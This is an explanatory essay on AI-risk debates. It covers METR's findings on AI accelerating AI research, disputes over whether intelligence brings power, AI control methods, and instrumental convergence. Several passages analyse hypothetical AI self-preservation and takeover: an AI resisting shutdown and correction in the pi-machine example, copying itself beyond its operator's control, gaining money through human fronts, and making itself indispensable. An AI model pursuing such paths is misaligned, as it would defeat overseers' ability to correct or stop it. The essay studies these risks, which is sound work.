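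The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Walsh's complaint that growth depends on the choice of scale therefore matters a great deal in practice.

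When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. However, including the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that one could still argue for a single jump from the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out.

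Faster AI research is evidence of self-improvement only if AI is causing the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called the figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates imply progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

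*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the pessimists' second premise, that feedback will carry AI far beyond human ability, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including measures of progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

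The published benchmark figures alone would support anything from almost no change to nearly a tripling. Accepting the central estimate of a doubling therefore requires trusting the people who saw the unpublished evidence, and accepting that AI caused most of it requires even more trust. There is some reason to trust them, because METR kept control of its conclusions, openly criticised the redactions, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period in question.

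A doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic, in a public report in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. The company was less certain in a private version, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

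At the start of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. The policy allows Anthropic to make this decision based on expectations alone, so the announcement doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

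### Why more code is not as much more research

Some companies publish figures far larger than a doubling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Suppose a researcher divides a forty-hour week equally between writing code and everything else, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the same work takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done in a week. If AI made the coding instant, the researcher would still get only twice as much done.

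Thomas Kwa of METR noticed in July 2026 that an eightfold increase in code doesn't fit a bottleneck this strict. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, instant coding would only double the number of experiments, and therefore the amount of code. Since the code rose eightfold, either researchers are using easily produced code in place of other work, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

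There is some evidence of both. An Anthropic researcher told METR that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, and that staff now test far more ideas with AI. Kwa has seen METR colleagues generate a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project.

To estimate the overall effect, Kwa uses a standard formula from economics:

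U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output has risen, β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises as a result. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. U barely changes if code and other work can replace each other somewhat more or less easily than the formula assumes. If AI helps less with the most important code, U falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

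This assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. From a trial in early 2025, METR estimated that developers wrote somewhere between about 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a value near the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2. His best guess is about 2.5, from coding alone. Not everyone at METR agrees with his assumptions.

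More productive researchers still need chips to test their ideas, so research speeds up by less than their productivity rises. Kwa borrows a rough rule under which making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research and development as a whole about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require making them 3.5 times as productive. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, discounts the gain more heavily. It estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering sped up AI progress 1.15-fold or 1.2-fold, because engineering is only part of the work, the work is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of better AI.

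Asking researchers how much faster they feel has not worked well. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal emoji polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in a May review for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

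Controlled trials now tend to underestimate AI's effect, while surveys tend to overestimate it. In February, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers in one study were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the work on which AI helps most, and probably underestimated its effect. Given these biases, there is a good case for measuring how fast the finished models improve, as METR did at Anthropic.

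### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of that improvement is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes about half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. A model may finish such a task much faster than a person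 would, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works unattended for 27 hours.

Time horizons are growing very fast, but it's less clear that their growth is still accelerating. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, so a doubling time of 3.6 months is much shorter than the long-run average. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. On this measure, most of the acceleration came before the period for which METR mostly credits AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method can speed up progress for a while even if AI did none of the research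 behind it.

The two findings are compatible because time horizons cover public models from every company, whereas METR's assessment included Anthropic's unreleased models. Even so, a steady doubling time means that growth is exponential rather than explosive.

How long a task AI can handle also depends heavily on whether a computer can check the answer. In March 2026 Redwood Research tentatively put the time horizon on very easily checked software tasks at a month or more, provided that someone set the models up well. Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

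### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, considers it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more. Some progress comes from training on more chips, which AI did not accelerate, so better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.

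The easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so researchers need still more help to sustain it. Cotra's rough estimate of today's speed-up in labour is tenfold, as if researchers worked in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This is well above Kwa's 3.5, mainly because Cotra accounts for progress that comes from training on more chips and for ideas getting harder to find. She notes that her estimate is close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls, though the polls are too unreliable for the match to lend it much support.

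Cotra says that if better AI keeps speeding up AI research, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The outcome depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose the pace of research has doubled once, and that this took two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If every further doubling takes the same amount of progress, the next will take a year and each later one half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model. If each doubling instead takes twice as much progress as the last, the pace will double only every two years. If the pace stays where it is, five years will bring ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. So far the pace has doubled at most once, which fits all three cases.

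Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried several other extrapolations. In most of them, a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Everyone in the group now thinks 2027 is likely, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down (Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks).

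Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, an acceleration as large as the one METR's figures imply had less than a 4% chance. The group took this as a reason to shorten its timelines. But because the measurement is so uncertain, its large gap from the forecasts should also be a reason to doubt the measurement.

The extrapolation could also fail because the evidence comes mostly from clear-cut tasks. METR itself considers the link between benchmark scores and broader ability uncertain. Companies can train AI intensively on tasks where a computer can mark the answer, but they can't as easily train it to choose a research direction, because success may take months to become clear. Anthropic says its models already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. If AI's judgement improves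 slowly, progress will come to depend on the few people who have good judgement. But no one has yet shown that it will improve slowly, and METR found models getting better at hard-to-score tasks as well.

The other main reason for doubt is limited computing power. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips, and training a successor takes time, so there is a limit to how short the generation time can get. Cotra's calculation assumes that more labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If the two are closer to perfect complements, as Whitfill and Wu found with one of their models, even a very large increase in labour would achieve little. METR's estimate is some evidence against the strictest form of this argument, since it would be hard for AI to cause most of a doubling if extra labour were useless. Computing power is also tripling every year,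 according to Kwa, which by his rule would make research about 1.6 times faster each year even if AI gave researchers no further help.

### Which sceptical claims survive

AI now plays a part in improving AI, and self-improvement doesn't always level off after a cycle or two. Anthropic's models have kept improving quickly for a year while doing more and more of the work. Defenders of El Louadi could rightly reply that this isn't self-improvement in Good's sense, because people still choose the goals and direct the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

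A sceptic can also accept everything METR measured and still see no sign of a singularity. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, notes that some observers regard AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing tools. Compilers and search engines also made programmers much faster, and some of those programmers wrote better compilers and search engines, without causing an intelligence explosion. That view is compatible with a doubled pace of research, but it would be very hard to reconcile with a second and third doubling, each arriving sooner than the last and without a matching increase in staff or chips.

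The pessimists' argument begins with AI that does AI research as well as people do, and current systems don't. But if METR is right, AI had already nearly doubled the pace of progress anyway. AI's poor judgement is therefore a reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration before AI can replace human researchers.

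## Whether greater intelligence would bring power over humans

The pessimists' third premise is that an AI far beyond human ability could take power from people. Many sceptics who accept that AI is improving quickly reject this premise, arguing that intelligence does not necessarily bring power. A chess program that plays better than any human has no power, while a president of ordinary intelligence can have the power to order a nuclear strike.

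In this section, intelligence means ability at intellectual work. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to carry it out. Power is what the system can change in the world, which depends on money, machinery, legal authority and people's cooperation as well as on ability.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their argument on this distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, a catastrophe would take two steps. Growing capability would give AI systems power, and that power would lead to a loss of human control. Pessimists doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they hope to give AI goals that would make its power harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the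 first step by limiting what AI systems are allowed to decide and do. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades and under human direction.

### Whether people with AI could keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans owe their power to technology and knowledge rather than to their brains. People today are biologically similar to their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI should be compared with people who also have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

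That comparison counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in people. It also assumes that the AI on the human side is about as good as the AI on the other side and works honestly for its users. If the system people need to control is also the most capable one they have, they must either rely on it or use a weaker one. The history doesn't clearly favour the sceptics either. If tools and accumulated knowledge made humans powerful despite their being rather weak primates, they could do the same for a machine that can use tools and has read most of what people have written.

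Narayanan and Kapoor objected that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, especially across species. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that size can't be either. A forty-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a person in one sense and smaller in another, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. This is a fair reply to the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be powerful.

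Narayanan and Kapoor agree that in chess a human can now do little better than defer to the machine. They expect few important tasks to be like this, because most work doesn't reward fast calculation the way chess does. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human performance: calculation speed in chess, the task itself in writing, and missing knowledge in medical research. More computing power removes only the first. But chess is not the only exception, since AI has also far outperformed human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins.

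Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. He argues that someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers later identified amateurs who beat them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability rises as tools improve, and that this was their point all along. In mid-2026 the best human forecasters were still ahead of language models, though the Forecasting Research Institute projected that the models would catch up by the middle of 2027. The models would have to clearly outperform people, not just match them, to refute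 the forecasting prediction.

Persuasion matters more for power, because an AI without a body has to act through people. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people have little to lose in tests of AI persuasion. In one test, subjects could lose at most a £20 bonus, which they could give to charity. Such tests are poor evidence that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. However, an AI seeking power might seldom need anyone to act against their own interests. People rent out servers, write software and deliver parcels for anyone who pays, and usually don't ask about the customer's larger plan.

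### How quickly people would give AI important decisions

An AI gains influence when people use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals start using the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage can happen only so fast. Electric power, for example, barely affected productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

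Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they couldn't be trained through repeated crashes, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

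Alexander argues that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine the pace. Doctors could open ChatGPT on their phones without a hospital committee's approval, and the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. In a survey of government employees, 51% said they used AI daily or several times a week. This shows that people will consult AI about serious matters without waiting for permission, but not that they let it decide. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can still ignore the answer, though a doctor who has stopped reading the answers critically has given up some power without formally agreeing to.

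Figures on the wider economy so far support Narayanan and Kapoor. They noted that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) observed in May that US economic growth was average and unemployment below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had expected in 2016 that AI would outperform them within five years.

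But the pessimists' argument doesn't require AI to spread evenly through the economy. Alexander's scenario depends on use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models to do research. *Lab vs. Life* similarly contrasts Alexander's scenario, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's, in which progress depends on repeated contact with real users. In their account, this contact slows progress and gives people many chances to intervene.

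Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. That is reasonable for an essay, but the gap is important. A decision to rely on AI could transfer power most directly in the armed forces, where fear of falling behind an enemy is also most likely to override caution. Alexander notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. These contracts make it hard to assume that the slowest adopters will determine how quickly AI spreads, though they don't show that AI will command anything.

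Alexander also thinks that a superintelligence could help to remove the obstacles, such as by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers who treat advanced AI as a universal solvent for human institutions. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that better AI would do less to overcome many of the barriers than people assume. A planning dispute may drag on because the neighbours want different things, and greater intelligence would not remove that disagreement, though a very capable adviser could help one side win.

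### Many ways to control a system

People often imagine controlling a superintelligence as keeping a giant brain locked in a box. Narayanan and Kapoor think this picture makes the problem look much harder than it is. They describe several methods that engineers already use on other complex systems:

- Audits check how a system behaves before and during its use.
- Monitoring alerts people when the system departs from what they expect.
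- Circuit breakers stop it automatically at a set limit, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.
- "Least privilege" gives it access only to what its current task requires.
- Reversible actions allow people to undo its mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on a person approving every action. They think such approval usually fails, because the person either approves everything without checking or loses business to a competitor who skips the step. They also expect organisations to test an AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran a factory.

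Narayanan and Kapoor believe that companies have good commercial reasons to keep their AI under control. Of four self-driving car companies they compare, Waymo had the best safety record and became the market leader. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media companies did not face the same commercial pressure, because it's much harder to trace harm to a feed of recommended posts. If people gradually handed decisions over to AI, the harm would probably be hard to trace too.

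Alexander accepts that control is useful but thinks it suits the early stages, when AI is close to human level. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else, but nothing is enough against Mossad, so the best plan is not to make an enemy of it. For the same reason, an intelligence agency with good passwords still checks whether its own staff are loyal. The analogy assumes that the AI is hostile and vastly more capable than its guards, which is what the two sides disagree about. But it does show that methods that work against ordinary faults may fail against an opponent that looks for ways round them.

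Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They had said little about recursive self-improvement because they thought many limits on AI's power lay outside the system, where better technical design could not remove them. For example, an AI that rewrote its own code would still need a permit to build a power station.

Narayanan returned to the subject in a September 2026 note, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work AI was doing. He warned that automating tasks doesn't guarantee faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, leaving humans the essential but hard-to-specify work in between. He considers this human bottleneck a good thing, because it keeps people involved enough in the process to stay in control.

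In the same note, Narayanan concedes that "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop with no people in it, is "where this balance of agency can break", and he proposes regulating it. So the argument that external limits will keep AI in check depends partly on people choosing to stay in that loop. The competitive pressure that reduces human approval to a formality could also push people out of AI research, and the companies building the most capable systems are under the most pressure.

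Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued in public debates that there will be many AI systems and that people could use well-behaved ones to stop a dangerous one. He expects that a system built specifically to stop another would have the advantage over a more general one with the same computing power.

This argument works best if progress is gradual and several developers stay close together. If one system pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion, the others might be unable to restrain it. The systems also need to fail independently. Narayanan mentions in another context that researchers all rely on the same or similar AI models, and several systems with the same blind spot would not provide much more protection than one. Even if the AIs kept any one of them from taking over, people might still have no say in what they did.

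### Dependence on mines, power plants and factories

Even a very capable AI depends on people to make its chips, maintain its buildings and generate its electricity. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers from Montreal and Google, argued in *Noema* in 2023 that this makes extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely. Before a superintelligence could do without humans, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, chip factories, power plants, data centres and the laying of internet cables, along with the logistics between them. Until then, a superintelligence should have reason to keep humans alive, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

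They also argue that full automation would require a series of major, visible steps, each of which would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. "After all, data centers do not build themselves", they write. They expect robotics to keep progressing much more slowly than software, because machinery, unlike software, can't be copied almost instantly.

An AI's dependence on people is a good argument against a sudden attack, because the AI would be destroying its own power supply. But the argument is mainly about extinction, and pessimists also fear a permanent loss of control, which dependence does much less to prevent. Employers depend on their workers and still decide what the workers make. An AI that needed humans to run its mines would have a reason to keep miners alive and working, but not to let them choose what the metal was used for. It also might not need all eight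 billion people.

A machine that understood it could not yet survive without people would also have a reason to wait before acting against them. Meanwhile, it could behave well and help them automate the economy, which they want to do anyway. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI might manipulate people into building power plants for it. They propose teaching the public about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as companies do against fraudulent emails. These measures make sense against today's scams, but would be a weak defence against an AI much more persuasive than any scammer.

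The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe are real, but they help only if somebody there is willing and able to say no. Most of them would look like good business news at the time. People would recognize an army of robots as a threat, but each new automated warehouse would look like an ordinary investment. People may therefore hand over power voluntarily, one step at a time, because each step is profitable.

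### An engineer without a factory

Suppose a company has an AI that can design better chips, engines and robots than any human engineer, but the AI owns nothing. Suppose too that it wants control over its own future, leaving aside how likely that is. To get that control, it would need money, a way to act outside the company, and people or firms to make things for it. It would also need a way to eventually make things without them, and some protection against being switched off.

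At first the AI engineer exists only as software in the company's data centre. Strict use of least privilege would leave it with no way to contact anyone outside. But an engineer that can't order parts, question suppliers or see test results is of little use, so the company has good reason to give it email, a budget and access to other computers. The company can record everything it does with them, which protects the company as long as a person or a trustworthy program reads and understands the records.

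The AI could earn its own money by working. The best evidence on whether AI can do this comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. At the time, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

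This is an enormous change in thirteen months, and it weakens the claim that AI does well only on artificial tests. Thompson, however, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet do any job from 2022 from start to finish. Both can be true because a job involves more than completing well-described projects. Somebody has to find the client, work out what the client really wants and deal with complaints. A freelancer whose work fell short six times in ten would also struggle to keep customers, although an AI that could recognize its good work could deliver only that.

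The index is even less informative about power. A person chooses the goal of each project, and people judge the result. A score of 100% would mean that AI could do the kinds of freelance work in the test, not that it could keep the money, hide what it was doing or pursue a plan of its own for months. Ordinary banks check their customers' identities, so the AI would need a person or a company to hold an account for it. One willing partner who took a share of the profits might be enough, and that partner would not need to know what the money was for.

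Next the AI would need someone to build its designs, but it would not have to own a factory. Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies by designing chips that other companies manufacture, and an AI with money and a human front could commission parts in the same way. Intelligence would help a great deal here, because better designs attract investors and suppliers. But this power would depend on other people's cooperation. Nvidia relies on contracts that courts enforce, and its suppliers could stop work. An AI with no legal standing could lose everything as soon as a supplier, a bank or the police discovered who the customer was.

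Doing without suppliers would be far harder, because the AI would need its own mines, power stations, chip plants and robots, and enough spare parts to keep them running. Better designs could shorten some of this work, but concrete still has to set, and a new chip plant needs machines that only a few companies know how to make. The construction would also be very hard to conceal, so if the AI had to finish it before it could threaten anyone, people would probably have years of warning.

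A highly intelligent AI might be able to avoid being switched off. It could copy itself to computers that the company running it doesn't control, which would require getting past security and finding a lot of specialised hardware. Or it could become too useful to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it. They offer this as evidence that institutions adopt new technology slowly, but it's also evidence that institutions are slow to get rid of what they already depend on. If hospitals, electricity grids and banks all ran on the AI, its owners could still turn it off, but few governments would want to accept the disruption.

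Superior engineering alone would not give the AI power over anyone, because at almost every stage it would need some person's permission, help or inattention. This is a strong argument against a takeover within days by a system that starts with nothing. It is a much weaker argument against a takeover over several years, because the AI would need the cooperation of only a few people at a time, while stopping it might require many people to agree that something is wrong.

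Speed could matter most of all. Suppose a government notices a worrying development and takes two years to pass a law. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling at their recent pace, they would increase about a hundredfold in those two years, to more than a year of full-time human work. The law would then apply to systems quite unlike the ones that prompted it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a hundredfold rise in capability need not bring anything like the same rise in adoption. But they accept that regulators could be too late if people adopted AI very quickly for consequential tasks. They had seen no example of this by April 2025, and they named the rate of adoption as a key figure to watch.

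## Whether its goals would endanger humans and could be corrected in time

The pessimists' fourth premise is that the goals of an AI powerful enough to take control from people would by default endanger them, and their fifth is that people would not correct the AI in time. The argument needs the fourth premise because such an AI would do people no harm if its goals matched theirs. Here, a machine has a goal if it reliably steers events towards some outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

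### A machine that calculates pi

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence's goals could be dangerous rests on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. One of his examples, which Gallow discusses in *Instrumental Divergence*, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can.

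More intelligence would make this machine better at its task, because it could find faster methods and design better chips. It would not necessarily make the machine give up the task. The machine could read everything ever written about ethics and predict correctly that people would find its project pointless. But it chooses its actions by how many digits they produce, and the opinion of humans doesn't change that number. This is the orthogonality thesis at work. Instrumental convergence then leads from the harmless goal to a dangerous plan:

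1. If someone switches the machine off, it calculates no more digits, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown.
2. If someone gives it a different goal, it will calculate fewer digits in future, so it has a reason to resist correction.
3. More computers produce more digits, so it has a reason to acquire chips, electricity and land. Pi has no last digit, so it never has enough.
4. People can switch it off, and they use electricity and land themselves, so it has a reason to stop them from doing either.

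The machine reaches the fourth step without disliking people, so Eden attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because anyone wants to enslave pigs. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without meaning to, and road builders destroy anthills without thinking about the ants.

Eden adds that expecting a machine to be kind is the same mistake as expecting it to be cruel. Hatred and sympathy are both human traits, and neither will appear in a machine by itself. Good intentions would not be enough. An AI that wanted people to be happy but did not understand how much they value freedom might keep them all on drugs.

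### Possible goals are not probable goals

The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could have a terrible goal or be devoted to human welfare, but it gives no probability for either.

The argument from instrumental convergence has a similar gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that showing power would help an agent achieve most goals doesn't show that the agent would seek it. The pessimists need to show something harder still, that the agent would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow makes the related point that a useful thing can take more time or effort to get than it is worth. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but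 he won't spend his life trying to become one. Similarly, an AI that only wants to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to conquer the world first, because that would delay getting the milk.

The pi machine is dangerous partly because it has only one goal, which it can never complete. An agent with several goals has to trade them off. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an agent to a country that seeks power but doesn't obliterate rival countries, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them.

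Pessimists can reply that these examples involve agents with limited opportunities. A bank robber risks prison, and a country that attacks all its rivals risks defeat. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that instrumental convergence often fails to predict what an agent will do, but argues that it predicts more when the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power could get almost anything it might want, so it would face fewer trade-offs. This is a good reply, but it makes the fourth premise depend on the disputed claim that an AI could gain such power.

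An AI's slight concern for humans might not protect them either, just as most people's goodwill toward orangutans doesn't protect the animals' forests. People's safety would depend on how much the AI cared about them and how much it would have to give up to leave them alone, and neither thesis settles those questions.

### Drives that nobody built in

LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker think pessimists wrongly assume that intelligence brings a drive to survive and dominate. Humans evolved that drive because their ancestors competed for food, mates and status. An AI has no such ancestors, so LeCun argued in 2019, with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, that it would have no survival instinct or urge to dominate unless engineers gave it one. Pinker accuses pessimists of projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto the idea of intelligence.

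This is a strong argument against the robot uprisings in films, and Eden agrees with it. But the pi machine avoids shutdown without a survival instinct, because it can't calculate when it is off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of this reply, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Russell's line shows that a drive to survive can arise without evolution, but not that it would be strong. A robot fetching coffee needs to survive for only a few minutes, and it doesn't need a power station.

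Gallow raises a more basic doubt about whether an AI would want anything at all. Plenty of technology is useful without wanting anything, and it isn't obvious why an AI that plays chess, writes emails and manages money should be different. The pessimists' best answer is that companies are competing to sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent would be a poor product if it didn't keep working towards the result when something went wrong.

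LeCun's argument also assumes that engineers decide which drives to include, whereas a modern AI's goals come out of its training.

### What the theorems on power prove

Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state is how well the agent could do from there on, averaged over all the goals it might have:

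Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from that state. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over possible goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

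Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or keep running and then settle in any one of nine other states, and each of these ten final states has a random reward between 0 and 1. Being off has a power of 0.5, the average of one random number. Running has a power of 0.9, the average of the best of nine. For a patient agent, shutdown is the best choice only if being off has the highest of the ten rewards, which is true of one goal in ten.

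Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. A state that offers all the options of another and more has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards, and keeping options open is usually best. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, later work extended the results to some agents that act imperfectly and to agents that learn their goals.

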